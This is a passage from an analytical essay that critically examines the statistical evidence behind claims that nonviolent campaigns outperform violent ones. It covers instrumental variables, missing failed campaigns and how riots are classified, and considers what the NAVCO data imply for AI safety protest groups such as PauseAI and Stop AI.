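Chenoweth has also argued that activists seldom know enough to match their tactics to their chances. They can't predict whether a government will shoot, and people in the same movement often disagree, so some take up arms while others refuse. This is a good argument against the idea that movements choose their tactics by calculating their odds. It is weaker against the invented example, in which nobody has to calculate anything. Organisers may know whether they can get 50,000 people into a square without knowing how the police will behave.

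### The search for an instrument

Chenoweth and Stephan's statistical reply was to use two-stage models with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable is a factor that influences the choice of tactic and affects the outcome only through that choice.

A charity wants to know whether its training course raises wages. People who sign up are keener than people who don't, so comparing the two groups' wages would be misleading. Instead, the charity gives away bus passes by lottery. Forty percent of the winners take the course, compared with 20 percent of the losers. A year later, the winners earn £10 a week more on average. If the pass affected wages only by getting more people to take the course, that £10 must come from the extra 20 percent of winners who took it, so the course raised their wages by an average of £50 a week.

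This works only if the pass changes how many people take the course and affects wages only through the course. The charity can check the first condition, but the second is much harder to check. If winners also use their passes to get to job interviews, some of the £10 has nothing to do with the course, and dividing by 0.2 makes the error five times as large.

In the study of resistance, the first stage uses conditions in a country to predict whether a campaign will be nonviolent. The second stage asks whether campaigns with a higher predicted chance of being nonviolent succeed more often. Williamson lists Chenoweth and Stephan's instruments as follows:

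- whether the campaign sought secession
- how mountainous the country was
- income per person
- how democratic the government was
- the state's military capacity
- ethnic diversity
- the number of civil conflicts under way
- whether a violent campaign was already going on
- whether the country was at war with another state

These factors might affect tactics, since mountains shelter guerrillas and an existing insurgency can arm new recruits. The other requirement is harder to meet, because the same factors can also affect a movement's chance of success whatever tactics it chooses. A state with a strong army is harder to defeat by any method, and a government fighting a foreign war may have fewer troops to use against its opponents at home. Mountains can help rebels survive and so win, apart from any effect on their decision to rebel.

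The book's fullest ordinary regressions also adjust for three of the nine instruments (secession, democracy and military capacity). Researchers usually adjust for a factor because it may influence success directly, which an instrument must not do.

Crabtree and Holbein make the same objection in general terms, calling the models' assumptions implausible, and they add that the estimates are unstable. The instability is also a practical problem, because a movement can't plan around an effect whose size depends on which instruments a researcher chose.

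Williamson had tested the instruments eight years earlier, using the campaign-years in NAVCO 2.0. They predicted tactics very well, so they met the first requirement. He checked the second with an overidentification test, which can be used when a model has more instruments than it needs. Different instruments can then each give an estimate of the same effect, and if all of them are valid, the estimates should differ only by chance. In his test the estimates disagreed, and a disagreement that large would occur less than 1 percent of the time if every instrument were valid.

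The test makes the assumption behind the 2011 models hard to defend without further evidence. It doesn't refute those models directly, because Williamson used a later dataset, left out the number of civil conflicts and allowed the effect of nonviolence to change over a campaign's life. It also can't show which instruments are faulty.

Williamson proposed using a country's fertility rate as the instrument instead. Countries with lower fertility tend to have greater equality between men and women, and where women are free to take part in politics, a movement can draw on more people and may be more inclined towards peaceful methods. With this instrument, he estimates that about a third of nonviolent campaigns win in their first year, and that the chance then falls by roughly 2.5 percentage points a year. Their advantage over armed campaigns is statistically clear only for the first several years.

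Fertility has its own weakness, because equality between the sexes may give a movement more potential supporters, which in Dahl and colleagues' model raises the chance of winning with either tactic. Williamson adjusted for the size of each campaign to address this, but that creates the same problem as holding turnout constant in the 2011 regressions. The fading advantage may itself be due to selection. If nonviolent campaigns bring down the weakest governments within a year, those still going in year five are the ones that faced the strongest governments.

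His estimates also vary widely. He estimates that, at the start of a campaign, nonviolence raises the chance of winning in a given year by 12 percentage points using Chenoweth and Stephan's instruments, 33 using fertility as the instrument, and 50 using fertility while treating their instruments as confounders. All three estimates are positive, which is some evidence that nonviolence helps, but they are too far apart to establish by how much.

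### Do ethnic minorities gain from nonviolence?

If selection matters, the advantage of nonviolence should depend on who is using it, and researchers have tested this most thoroughly with ethnicity. In *Effective for Whom?*, Manekin and Mitts (2022) combined NAVCO 2.0 with data on ethnic groups and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded less often when the group behind them was a minority or shut out of government. Each step up their scale of political status, on which 7 is the highest score, added about 5 percentage points to the advantage of nonviolence.

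Manekin and Mitts thought one reason might be that the public sees minority protesters as more threatening. They ran survey experiments in the United States and Israel in which people read about identical protests by different groups. Americans rated Black protesters 0.24 points more violent on an 11-point scale. Israelis rated protesters of Ethiopian background 0.43 points more violent, and Arab protesters 0.62. The widest gap was in the need for police action, which Israelis rated 0.96 points higher for Arab protesters.

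Selection can't explain these differences, because the researchers decided which description each person read. But most of the differences are small, and they concern opinions about a protest, which may or may not affect whether a campaign wins.

Dollbaum, Borbáth and Dollbaum (2023), in *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022*, reanalysed both parts of the study. They found that almost 80 percent of the rows in the campaign data were complete duplicates of others, so long campaigns counted many times over and the results looked more certain than they were. When they used one row for each ethnic group in a campaign, the 5-point effect fell to 2 points. With one row per campaign, it became minus 1. Neither result was statistically significant.

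This leaves the finding uncertain but doesn't disprove it. The standard error in both cases was 4 points, so a 95 percent interval around the estimate of 2 runs from about minus 6 to 10, which includes the original 5. When Dollbaum and colleagues used a simpler measure, whether a group was excluded from power, the effect kept its direction but shrank by about half and lost statistical significance. Weighting the survey samples to match the two countries' populations made the results less consistent but mostly didn't change their direction.

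One check relevant to the model of audiences accounted for a group's political status. In some analyses, the group's size then mattered much less to the success of its nonviolent campaigns, or not at all. That would be a problem for a theory based on numbers, because it suggests that a small group with allies in government may be better placed than a large one without them.

Bivens and Thurber found that minorities still did better with nonviolence than with violence. They argue that how well nonviolence seems to work for minorities depends on what it is compared with. Earlier studies had mostly asked whether it works as well for minorities as for majorities. But a minority can choose only its tactics, so the useful comparison is with minorities that took up arms. Being excluded from power is a handicap in armed rebellion too, and studies that look only at nonviolence miss this.

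Comparing ethnic minority movements only with each other holds ethnic status constant. The advantage of nonviolence remains in this comparison, whereas in the invented example it vanished within each kind of movement. Selection by ethnic status therefore can't fully explain the advantage, but selection by popularity still could if the minorities that chose nonviolence had more supporters, more allies or a less determined opponent.

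### Finding a fair comparison

A small AI safety group using any of these datasets should ask which movements resembled the group before they chose a tactic, because the overall success rate of nonviolent campaigns is an average over movements that mostly had something the group may lack.

Differences in political setting rule out a large share of NAVCO's campaigns as comparisons for AI safety advocacy. Dahl and colleagues found that the kind of nonviolent campaign NAVCO records was much more likely to begin in non-democracies, while groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI work largely where people can vote, lobby and sue. They also note that NAVCO leaves out the independence movements of Quebec, Scotland and Catalonia because these relied on conventional politics. Those movements' methods are closer to those of an organisation trying to get a bill through Congress than to those of the crowds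 that brought down Marcos.

The group should then try to estimate its audience, which is not the same as its membership. The audience could be enormous, since a law on advanced AI would affect nearly everyone, or tiny, if few people care enough to give up an afternoon. The group could get some idea by asking a sample of the public to do something small, such as call a legislator, and then something that takes more effort.

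A small audience would be a reason to doubt that mass protest will work, but not a reason to turn to violence. Dahl and colleagues' model covers only direct action against a government and leaves out lobbying, lawsuits and expert advice, all of which a small group can do. They warn that violence is likely to drive away a government's supporters when a movement has to win them over. That warning is relevant to a campaign for AI legislation, which has to win over a majority of legislators.

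Initial size is the hardest characteristic to match when comparing movements, because NAVCO 2.0 includes a campaign only once its events attract at least 1,000 people. The relevant comparison for a group of 30 is all movements that once had 30 members, including those that never grew, but hardly any of these movements are in the data.

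## Failed campaigns that were never recorded

Besides groups that never grew, NAVCO is missing some failed nonviolent campaigns that were large enough to qualify, because its compilers never heard of them or overlooked them. These omissions make nonviolence look more successful, relative to armed revolt, than it was.

### Why violence gets into the record

Failed nonviolent campaigns are the most likely to go unrecorded, especially those from before social media. Historians will write about any campaign that brings down a government, whatever its methods, and foreign journalists and compilers of war statistics notice the casualties of a failed armed revolt. A failed nonviolent campaign may leave little more than a banned organisation and some short prison sentences.

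Dworschak calls this a streetlight effect, after the joke about a drunk who drops his keys in the dark but looks under a lamp because the light is better there. NAVCO's compilers know about the problem. A 2015 article on collecting data about nonviolent action, co-written by Chenoweth, calls it "violence bias".

Unrecorded failures could make nonviolent campaigns look more successful than violent ones even if both succeed equally often. Suppose there are 100 campaigns of each kind, and 30 of each succeed. The compilers of a dataset find all the violent campaigns and all the nonviolent successes, but only 28 of the 70 nonviolent failures. In their dataset, nonviolent campaigns succeed 52 percent of the time (30 of 58) and violent ones 30 percent. That is close to the published gap, but the example produces it only by assuming that the compilers missed 60 percent of the nonviolent failures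 and none of the violent ones. The actual distortion depends on how many failures are missing.

### Lehoucq's search in South America

In his 2015 article "Does Nonviolence Work?", the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq argued that the data behind the 2011 book left out 13 South American campaigns that met its criteria. Dworschak reports that 11 of them were nonviolent and that only three of those 11 succeeded. That 27 percent success rate is about half the rate for the nonviolent campaigns in the dataset.

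Chenoweth replied in the same journal in 2016, accepting that the dataset lacked some cases, as first versions usually do, but noting that Lehoucq may have used different inclusion criteria. The objection is reasonable, because if his criteria were looser, some of the 13 wouldn't belong in the dataset, and applying the same criteria everywhere might add armed campaigns too. But it doesn't settle how many of the 13 the compilers should have found under their own rules.

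Even if all eleven nonviolent campaigns belong in the dataset, adding them alone changes the nonviolent success rate only slightly. The full dataset has 49 nonviolent failures and about 55 successes, so adding eight failures and three successes lowers the rate from 53 percent to about 50 percent.

Many more cases may be missing outside South America. If those also succeeded 27 percent of the time, it would take about 105 of them, roughly as many nonviolent campaigns as the dataset already contains, to lower the nonviolent success rate to 40 percent. No number of such cases could lower it below 27 percent, which is about the success rate of the violent campaigns. Eleven cases are too few to show what a worldwide search would find, but they suggest that the compilers were more likely to miss nonviolent failures than nonviolent successes. Another critic, Alexei Anisin, argues that many successful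 violent revolutions are also missing. Including them would raise the violent success rate and narrow the gap further.

### How one added failure changes the result

Dworschak asked how many unrecorded failed campaigns it would take to make the book's result statistically insignificant. He used Model 7, the fullest of the book's regressions in which the estimate for nonviolence is significant by itself.

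To make the test realistic, he used the 28 failed nonviolent campaigns that Model 7 leaves out for lack of data. He filled the gaps using multiple imputation, which generates several plausible values for each missing one based on patterns in the rest of the data. He made 50 versions of each campaign, for a pool of 1,400. To simulate two overlooked failures, for example, he drew two entries from the pool at random, added them to the 134 campaigns in the model and ran the regression again. He did this 10,000 times for each number of added failures from one to five.

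The p-value in the original model is about 0.07, which is significant at the 10 percent level. After Dworschak added a single failed campaign, it was above 0.1 in most runs, and so no longer significant at that level. He got much the same result when he filled the gaps from updated versions of the book's own sources instead.

One campaign can overturn this famous finding because the result was barely statistically significant to begin with. Given the imprecision of Model 7's estimate, its odds ratio has to be at least 2.4 to be significant at the 10 percent level, and it is 2.6. The difference between those two odds ratios matters little in practice for a movement choosing its tactics.

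Dworschak's simulation deliberately adds back only failures. The 28 it adds are in NAVCO but left out of Model 7, which also leaves out about as many nonviolent successes. This suits a test of what happens if only failures go unrecorded, but the result does not estimate what complete data would show.

The evidence for nonviolence is much more robust when the models don't control for turnout. Without that control, Model 7's result remains significant in most runs with up to 17 added failures, and Model 8's with up to seven. Seven is not a wide margin, since Lehoucq's list contains eight nonviolent failures from South America alone. Leaving out turnout also makes the estimates more vulnerable to confounding by a movement's initial popularity.

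Dworschak again drew random samples from the original 134 campaigns, this time gradually making nonviolent failures more likely to be drawn. The last three columns of this table show how often each model's estimate favoured nonviolence, whether or not it was statistically significant.

| Relative chance of drawing a nonviolent failure | Typical nonviolent successes | Typical violent successes | Model 7 | Model 7 without turnout | Model 8 without turnout |
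|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 29 of 50 | 23 of 84 | 93% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 1.4 | 27 of 55 | 21 of 78 | 78% | 99.5% | 94% |
| 2 | 25 of 61 | 20 of 73 | 51% | 95% | 83% |

In the bottom row, nonviolent campaigns still succeed 41 percent of the time and violent ones 27 percent. Yet with turnout held constant, Model 7 is about as likely to favour violence as nonviolence, so differences in turnout and the model's other factors roughly account for the remaining gap. Without turnout, the same model still favours nonviolence 95 percent of the time. Missing failures are therefore a much bigger problem for the claim that nonviolence helps campaigns of a given size than for the claim that it helps overall.

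### How many failures would close the gap

The raw success rates are harder to overturn. Among the same 134 campaigns, 29 of the 50 nonviolent ones succeeded (58 percent), compared with 23 of the 84 violent ones (27 percent). Adding 56 nonviolent failures to the dataset, and nothing else, would make the rates equal. In that case, the 21 nonviolent failures already in the dataset would be only about a quarter of the real number.

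A comparison of raw rates can use all 323 campaigns because it doesn't need the background data that Model 7 requires. In that comparison, about 110 missing failures would equalise the rates.

If failed armed campaigns are also missing from the data, more nonviolent failures would have to be missing to close the gap. Rebels arrested before they fire a shot may be as hard to find in the historical record as a march that nobody joined. *Words and deeds*, a study by Cunningham, Gleditsch and colleagues of how political disputes escalate, acknowledges that its data may miss attempts at mobilisation with too few deaths or participants to qualify. If 20 failed armed campaigns were missing from the smaller sample, 81 nonviolent failures would have to be missing to close the gap, instead of 56.

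Chenoweth and Stephan tried an extreme test in their 2011 book. They imagined that half of the violent campaigns, about 109, were failed nonviolent ones, and found that even this would not make violence more effective. By the arithmetic above, it would bring the two success rates roughly level. But as Dworschak points out, the test compares only tactics and outcomes, without adjusting for any of the confounders that the book discusses.

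One missing failure can make Model 7's result statistically insignificant, while it takes 56 to equalise the raw rates, because significance and equal rates are different tests. If a poll of 1,000 voters in a two-way race finds 527 supporting one candidate, the lead is statistically significant at the 10 percent level. If one supporter switched sides, the lead would no longer be significant, but 27 would have to switch to erase it. Likewise, a few overlooked campaigns can make the adjusted result inconclusive without coming close to reversing the raw gap.

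The raw gap has persisted, which is a good reason to doubt that missing failures explain all of it. The rest could still be due to other differences between the movements that choose each tactic.

### Attempts to fill in the record

To study how nonviolent uprisings affect economic growth, Ustyuzhanin and Fain (2025), in *Short-Term Shocks, Long-Term Shifts*, added some campaigns that NAVCO 1.3 had missed. They note that 52 percent of NAVCO's nonviolent campaigns achieved full or limited success, and warn that the streetlight effect may have inflated this figure. They cite Dworschak for the warning, so it isn't independent evidence. Because the 52 percent includes limited successes, it is also less impressive than the book's 53 percent, which counts only full successes.

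NAVCO grew from 323 campaigns to the 627 that the Ash Center reports, but the newer version also covers 15 more years, so the increase doesn't show how many older campaigns the compilers had overlooked. Dworschak found that the documentation for version 1.3 was the first in its series to mention using news articles to find candidate campaigns. He welcomes the change, but says it is unclear which searches the compilers ran and for which periods. News archives have biases too, and are likely to be more useful for finding recent protests than for finding a strike in the 1920s that local censors kept out of the papers.

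Another approach is to avoid lists of campaigns. V-Dem, which measures democracy by surveying experts, estimates mass mobilisation in each country going back to 1900. An expert can report that a country saw many protests in a given year even if none of them became famous. But when Dworschak was writing, the estimates didn't include how violent the mobilisation was, so they couldn't replace NAVCO's comparison of tactics.

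### The odds for a new group

Better searches would find more large campaigns that failed, but would still miss groups that never grew. To gauge how much organised opposition stays small, Cunningham and colleagues identified organisations by their demands rather than by the size of their crowds. For a random sample of 101 countries between 1960 and 2012, excluding established democracies, they recorded whether any organisation was challenging an election result, calling for leaders to leave office or seeking a new political system.

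They then checked 1,972 country-years in which organisations were making such demands. About 74 percent had neither a civil war nor a nonviolent campaign over control of the government. Only 126, or 6 percent, had a nonviolent campaign large enough to be included in NAVCO. In Kazakhstan, opposition parties called for the president's resignation for years without building a mass movement. Ukrainian groups pressed for political change from the early 1990s, but large crowds did not come out until the Orange Revolution of 2004. A dataset of mass campaigns would leave out Kazakhstan's opposition entirely, along with most of the years when Ukraine's had little support.

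The 6 percent figure counts years in a country, not groups, and some of the organisations may never have tried to bring out a crowd, so it is not the chance that a small group will grow. But it shows that the campaigns in NAVCO are a small and unusual part of organised opposition.

A new AI protest group can win by growing into a mass campaign that succeeds, or by getting what it wants while it is still small. NAVCO's success rates apply only to groups that have already become mass campaigns. Suppose one new group in 50 becomes a mass campaign, and half of those succeed. A new group's chance of winning through a mass campaign would be 1 percent, even though the dataset would show a success rate of 50 percent. Nobody knows the real figure for AI groups.

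Small groups' successes are missing too. Insiders helped bring about the UK's AI Security Institute without a mass movement, so a dataset of large protests would not include their success. NAVCO's rates therefore don't measure an AI safety group's chances, and the group can't assume that its chances are worse than those rates suggest.

The missing groups are not evidence in favor of violence either. Chenoweth and Stephan's theory implies that peaceful tactics help a small group grow. If they do, NAVCO leaves out part of the benefit of those tactics, because it includes groups only once they are large. It also leaves out armed groups that collapse early.

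To estimate a new group's odds, researchers would need to list similar groups when they were founded and follow all of them, including the ones that folded. *(Un)organized protest* (Vullers, Bakken and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with some of this information. It covers 2,583 organisations that took part in protests in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean between 1990 and 2017, and gives the years they began and ended. But it includes only organisations that took part in a recorded protest, and these regions are a poor match for the politics of AI in Washington or London. AI safety groups could start their own list of each group's founding date, size, tactics and demands, but they would need to start early, before the groups that fail take down their websites.

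## What the labels "violent" and "nonviolent" compare

Even with a complete list of campaigns, NAVCO's compilers would have to classify each one as violent or nonviolent, and their classifications would surprise many people who quote the results. They count Egypt's 2011 revolution as nonviolent, as the sociologist Benjamin Case points out in *Speaking of Riots*. Yet crowds burned down between a quarter and a third of the country's police stations, according to *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Kadivar and Ketchley, 2018).

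### How a campaign gets its label

In NAVCO, nonviolent action means political action outside the usual channels that doesn't directly threaten or harm an opponent's physical well-being. Most campaigns mix methods, so the compilers classify each one by its main method. Chenoweth and Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015) explains that a campaign qualifies as nonviolent if it relies overwhelmingly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and sit-ins, and if its leaders reject violence and urge supporters to stay peaceful when provoked. Some fighting doesn't disqualify a campaign, because people in a tense conflict may hit back in self-defence or follow the lead of government agents planted in the crowd.

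NAVCO 1.1 gives each campaign one label for its whole duration. The documentation for *Selection from the NAVCO dataset v. 2.0* describes these labels as based on "ideal types", which are simplified pure forms that researchers compare with real cases. NAVCO 2.0 lets the label change from year to year, but each year must still be labeled either violent or nonviolent.

Kadivar and Ketchley trace the "violent" label mainly to the Correlates of War project, which requires armed combatants and at least 1,000 battle deaths, a much higher threshold than most readers would guess. Riots and arson fall far below it, so they are counted in the nonviolent category. The headline finding therefore compares warfare with mainly civilian struggle. In his book *Street Rebellion*, Case describes this as comparing "armed struggle to civilian struggle", a line Remski (2025) quotes in *Who benefits from strong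 but false claims about the empirical success*.

The 2011 book uses a wider definition of violence in its case studies than in its statistics. Kadivar and Ketchley note that the wider definition includes sabotage and other property damage, and that Chenoweth and Stephan treat stone-throwing by young Palestinians in the first intifada as violence that hurt the Palestinian cause. Neither the 26 percent success rate for violent campaigns nor the 53 percent rate for nonviolent ones applies to sabotage, though a reader could easily conclude that the first does. If activists wrecked the equipment in an empty data centre, that would count as violence under the definition used in the case studies, but the success rates don't estimate whether it would help or harm their campaign.

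Riots are common in campaigns labeled nonviolent. Abbs and Gleditsch (2020), in *Ticked off, but scared off?*, checked NAVCO's nonviolent campaigns against a separate database of social conflict and found more than two riots in half of them. Chenoweth and Shay report that incidental violence has become more frequent in recent campaigns. Chenoweth and colleagues acknowledge in their article on NAVCO 3.0 that datasets that classify whole campaigns may mislabel some that mixed violent and nonviolent tactics.

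### Recounting the campaigns that had riots

Anisin's *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) replaced the two labels with four: nonviolent, unarmed violence (such as riots and stone-throwing), reactive violence (in which people fought back against the state) and fully violent. It also added campaigns that NAVCO had missed and others from the 19th century. By its count, 48 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 61 percent of those with unarmed violence, 60 percent of those with reactive violence and 30 percent of the fully violent ones.

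Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, accept that dividing campaigns into violent and nonviolent is a problem if riots helped a "nonviolent" campaign win. But they object that Anisin never says how much violence qualifies a campaign for one of his new categories. He classifies Madagascar's 1991–93 campaign as unarmed violence, though newswire reports mention rock-throwing at only about three of its 147 events.

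A loose rule like this can by itself give the "unarmed violence" category a high success rate. Suppose every protest event has a 2 percent chance of including some rock-throwing. A campaign of ten events then has an 18 percent chance of at least one such incident, while a campaign of 147 events has a 95 percent chance. If one incident is enough to put a campaign in the category, nearly every big campaign will end up there. Big campaigns also win more often, so the category will have a high success rate even if the rock-throwing had no effect.

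Onken and colleagues make the same point about size, adding that journalists pay more attention to large movements and so report more of their violence. They quote the sociologist William Gamson, who studied American protest groups for years and wrote that "violence is more a symptom of success than a cause". They also doubt that 19th-century victories can guide movements today, since rebels then could often match a government's weapons.

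In *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance* (2021), Anisin replied by defending unarmed violence as a separate category and arguing that the two-way split does not compare like with like. He is right that NAVCO's "nonviolent" label covers a great deal of fighting. But his recount can't show that the fighting helped, because the campaigns in his four groups also differed in other ways, as did those in NAVCO's two groups.

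### Whether riots help

Kadivar and Ketchley used monthly data to look for an effect of riots on political opening, which they defined as a rise of at least three points on a 21-point democracy scale. They followed 103 nondemocratic countries from 1990 to 2004, using counts of protest events from Reuters reports, and recorded 88 openings. One standard deviation more rioting in a month was associated with an 8 percent higher estimated rate of opening in the next month.

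Peaceful protest has at least as good a record in the same data. The figure was 15 percent for picketing and parades and 19 percent for demonstrations, a catch-all category that includes some violent ones. The riot count is also rough, since it includes prison uprisings, football riots and stampedes.

The most important test is in a footnote. Months with many riots also tend to have many peaceful protests, so Kadivar and Ketchley put both into one model. Both estimates stayed positive, but the one for unarmed violence was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). The data can't separate the effect of the riots from that of the peaceful protests around them. Kadivar and Ketchley also say they lack an instrumental variable, which they would need to rule out a hidden common cause.

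Their case study of Egypt shows how riots might help. Attacks on police stations drew officers away from the main protests and broke their morale, so the crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square faced less repression. Where residents left the police alone, security forces stayed on the streets and kept breaking up demonstrations. This plausibly explains how riots can weaken a government that depends on riot police, but a legislature considering an AI bill does not depend on them in that way.

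Other studies disagree about riots. Onursal, Hobbs and Wells (2024), in *Violence, what is it good for?*, examined 119 countries from 1990 to 2019 and found that governments gave way to protesters more often in years with more riotous protests. Abbs and Gleditsch found that in Africa, large nonviolent campaigns were less likely to emerge after riots, and existing ones were more likely to collapse when rioting increased. These results account for the fact that protest was often already growing when a riot broke out. Before that adjustment, they had found that peaceful protest was more frequent in the six months after a riot than in the six months before.

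In a 2023 review of this research, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth concludes that organised armed violence seems to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances, while the effects of unarmed violence are more ambiguous. NAVCO therefore can't support the claim that a single act of minor property damage will make a movement fail.

Doubts about the nonviolent advantage are not evidence that violence works. Even in Anisin's recount, fully violent campaigns had the lowest success rate of the four groups. The evidence that riots may help is correlational, and Kadivar and Ketchley's comes entirely from countries that were not democracies. In the database that Abbs and Gleditsch used, 88 percent of riots were spontaneous, so a correlation between riots and success would not show what would happen if a group planned one.

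### Armed groups alongside peaceful campaigns

A violent flank is a group that uses violence alongside a mainly nonviolent campaign with the same goal. It might help the campaign by making the peaceful campaigners look reasonable in comparison, or by creating a crisis that the government settles by negotiating with them. It might also harm the campaign by giving the government an excuse for a crackdown and frightening supporters away.

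Chenoweth and Schock tested these ideas on the 106 nonviolent campaigns in version 1.1. They counted any armed group active in the country at the time as a flank, even if it had no connection to the campaign. Of the 48 campaigns with a flank, 22 succeeded (46 percent), compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60 percent). Campaigns whose own members took up arms had the lowest success rate, at 41 percent.

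None of Chenoweth and Schock's ten regressions found a statistically significant effect of violent flanks on success, though every estimate was in the direction of harm. They write that their sample is too small to give much confidence in these results, yet they also say they can rule out a general benefit from violent flanks. That is a little too strong, because a small general benefit remains possible, although a large one looks unlikely. If a campaign has a 60 percent chance of success without a violent flank, the 95 percent interval in their simplest model for its chance with one runs from 26 to 67 percent.

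Chenoweth and Schock did find a clear difference in turnout. After adjusting for the country's population, they put average participation at about 50,000 in campaigns with a violent flank and 100,000 in those without. Their regression coefficient implies a larger gap, with flanked campaigns about a third the size of the others, though the interval runs from 14 to 84 percent of the others' size. Since larger campaigns succeed more often, they infer that violent flanks harm campaigns indirectly by discouraging participation.

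This inference has the same weakness as the comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns, because flanks do not appear at random. A brutal government could both keep crowds small and drive some of its opponents to take up arms. Or small crowds could frustrate members, who then turn to violence. Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that low turnout may cause flanks rather than result from them, but argue that all these campaigns faced roughly comparable conditions and that the use of arms may be close to random. Dahl and colleagues' findings on how movements choose their tactics make this argument hard to accept.

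Case studies can at least show the order of events. Chenoweth and Schock chose four campaigns in which the armed group already existed or emerged when participation was at its peak. They judge that violence seriously damaged the campaigns in Burma in 1988 and South Africa from 1952 to 1961, both of which failed. They judge that it had both good and bad effects in the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and South Africa from 1983 to 1994, where the campaigns succeeded. They conclude that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed "despite" violent flanks but "seldom because of them".

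This is a reason for AI safety groups to keep well away from anyone planning violence, even though the study can't prove that violence would cost them supporters. The study doesn't show whether Stop AI's blockades help or hurt PauseAI, because a group that blocks doorways is not an armed flank. Chenoweth and Schock mention an older study closer to this question, in which Gamson took a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones shared their cause. Later researchers have used experiments to test how radical groups affect public support, which avoids the problem of selection.

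### Counting events instead of campaigns

NAVCO 3.0 codes each day's actions separately as violent, nonviolent or mixed, which avoids the problem of applying one label to a whole campaign. It also records the extent of any property damage and distinguishes between strikes, boycotts, protests and nonviolent interventions such as sit-ins.

Chenoweth and colleagues used these data to study which actions won concessions. Governments made concessions on only 673 of 43,704 event-days, or 1.5 percent. Of these, 612 followed nonviolent actions and 61 followed violent ones. Nonviolent actions were also more common, so it is fairer to compare rates. Concessions followed 2.3 percent of nonviolent event-days and 0.35 percent of violent ones.

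That ratio, between six and seven to one, is far larger than the twofold gap between campaigns, but it is no better as an estimate of what a movement would gain by changing tactics. Rebels who plant a bomb usually want much more than strikers seeking back pay, which a government can grant quickly. The nonviolent entries also include verbal appeals and political engagement, and a government that is already talking to its opponents may be ready to make concessions.

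A researcher could use the same data to compare strikes with rallies in one country, which would be more useful to AI campaigners than another comparison with armed revolt. But the number of concessions is small, averaging about 24 per country for nonviolent actions before they are divided by tactic. The data cover the United States only from 2007 to 2011. The concession scale also measures what the state did, so it would miss a promise by a company such as Anthropic to stop a training run.

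### Dilemma actions

Comparing nonviolent campaigns with each other is another way to get closer to the choices campaigners face. *Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success* (McClennen, Popovic and Wright, 2022) does this for dilemma actions, a tactic that leaves an opponent with only bad responses. In 1982, people in the Polish town of Świdnik protested against propaganda by taking their television sets for a walk in wheelbarrows during the evening news. The authorities could let the protest spread or punish people for going for a walk. They brought the curfew forward to 7 p.m., which annoyed the public even more.

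McClennen and colleagues looked for dilemma actions in the 320 nonviolent campaigns in NAVCO 1.3 and found at least one in about a third of the campaigns. If a limited success counts as half a success, campaigns with a dilemma action succeeded 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 49.5 percent for the rest. In two statistical models that adjusted for campaign length, changes over time and differences between countries, the advantage was about 11 and 16 percentage points.

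They also checked whether the campaigns that used dilemma actions were simply better organised. Dilemma actions were no more common in campaigns that were larger, more diverse or more hierarchical, or in those that had political parties on their side. This result is reassuring, and most studies of tactics don't check as much. But they had these details for only 216 of the 320 campaigns, and they had no measure of the organisers' skill or training. Organisers who can devise dilemma actions are probably good at other parts of campaigning too.

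The definition causes more problems. McClennen and colleagues say that all dilemma actions receive some media attention, so a stunt that nobody noticed doesn't count. They acknowledge that failed actions may also be less newsworthy. They also include some actions that show a campaign was already very strong, such as the 2018 general strike in Armenia, when about 150,000 people gathered in the capital's main square. A campaign that strong has a good chance of winning whether or not its opponent faces a dilemma.

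The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the tactic. Srdja Popovic, who co-wrote it, runs an organisation that trains activists in nonviolent methods, so an independent replication would be useful. Even taken at face value, the estimates most relevant to AI campaigners are modest, at about 5 points in the most recent decade and under 6 points against the most democratic governments.

The idea is still worth trying, because many dilemma actions are cheap and legal. For example, AI safety campaigners could collect an AI company's public warnings about the technology into a short statement and invite its executives to sign it in front of reporters. Signing would give the campaign an endorsement, and refusing would look like disowning the company's own warnings. Blocking the company's entrance creates a weaker dilemma, since many people would think it reasonable for the police to clear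 a doorway.

### Choices the campaign data never compare

The main decisions for an AI safety group are between tactics that NAVCO's campaign data either put under the same label or leave out.

| Choice | In NAVCO's campaign data | In NAVCO 3.0's event data |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying or marching | Lobbying is outside the definition of nonviolent action | Separate categories for political engagement and protest |
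| Permitted rally or blockade | Both count as nonviolent | Separate categories for protest and nonviolent intervention |
| Hunger strike or petition | No separate success rate for either | Hunger strikes share a main code with rallies, strikes and riots |
| Blockade or damage to empty property | No separate success rate for either | A scale for the extent of property damage |

The event data make some of these comparisons possible in principle, but Chenoweth and colleagues did not report success rates for any of them. Lobbying and marching are especially hard to compare. Onken and colleagues treat lobbying, negotiation and elections as a separate approach to political change, with its own vast literature. A group dividing its budget between lobbyists and rallies would have to draw on both literatures. A study of lobbying may count an amended clause as a win, while most NAVCO campaigns had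 to bring down a government or win independence to count as successes.

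## The 3.5 percent rule and its use by Stop AI

NAVCO is also famous for the claim that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5 percent of its population, and Stop AI has made that percentage its target. In an undated proposal, the group describes what it calls a "very simple" plan to spread the word through civil disobedience and ordinary protests until 3.5 percent of Americans have joined in, then turn to China and Russia. "If we get that 3.5% population threshold we can stop AI development," the group writes. The proposal mentions OpenAI's o3 model, so it was written no earlier than December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. Stop AI may have changed its strategy since.

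Stop AI correctly describes the research as being about overthrowing a tyrannical government, and applies it to AI policy by arguing that the US government is tyrannical because it refuses to protect people from AI. But NAVCO's compilers chose campaigns by their goals, not by whether the government was tyrannical. Stop AI wants governments to destroy every AI model at least as capable as GPT-4, disband the companies that build them and ban AI-generated text, images and video. It doesn't demand that the president resign. A president could fall without any of these demands being met, since the successor might also want to keep the models.

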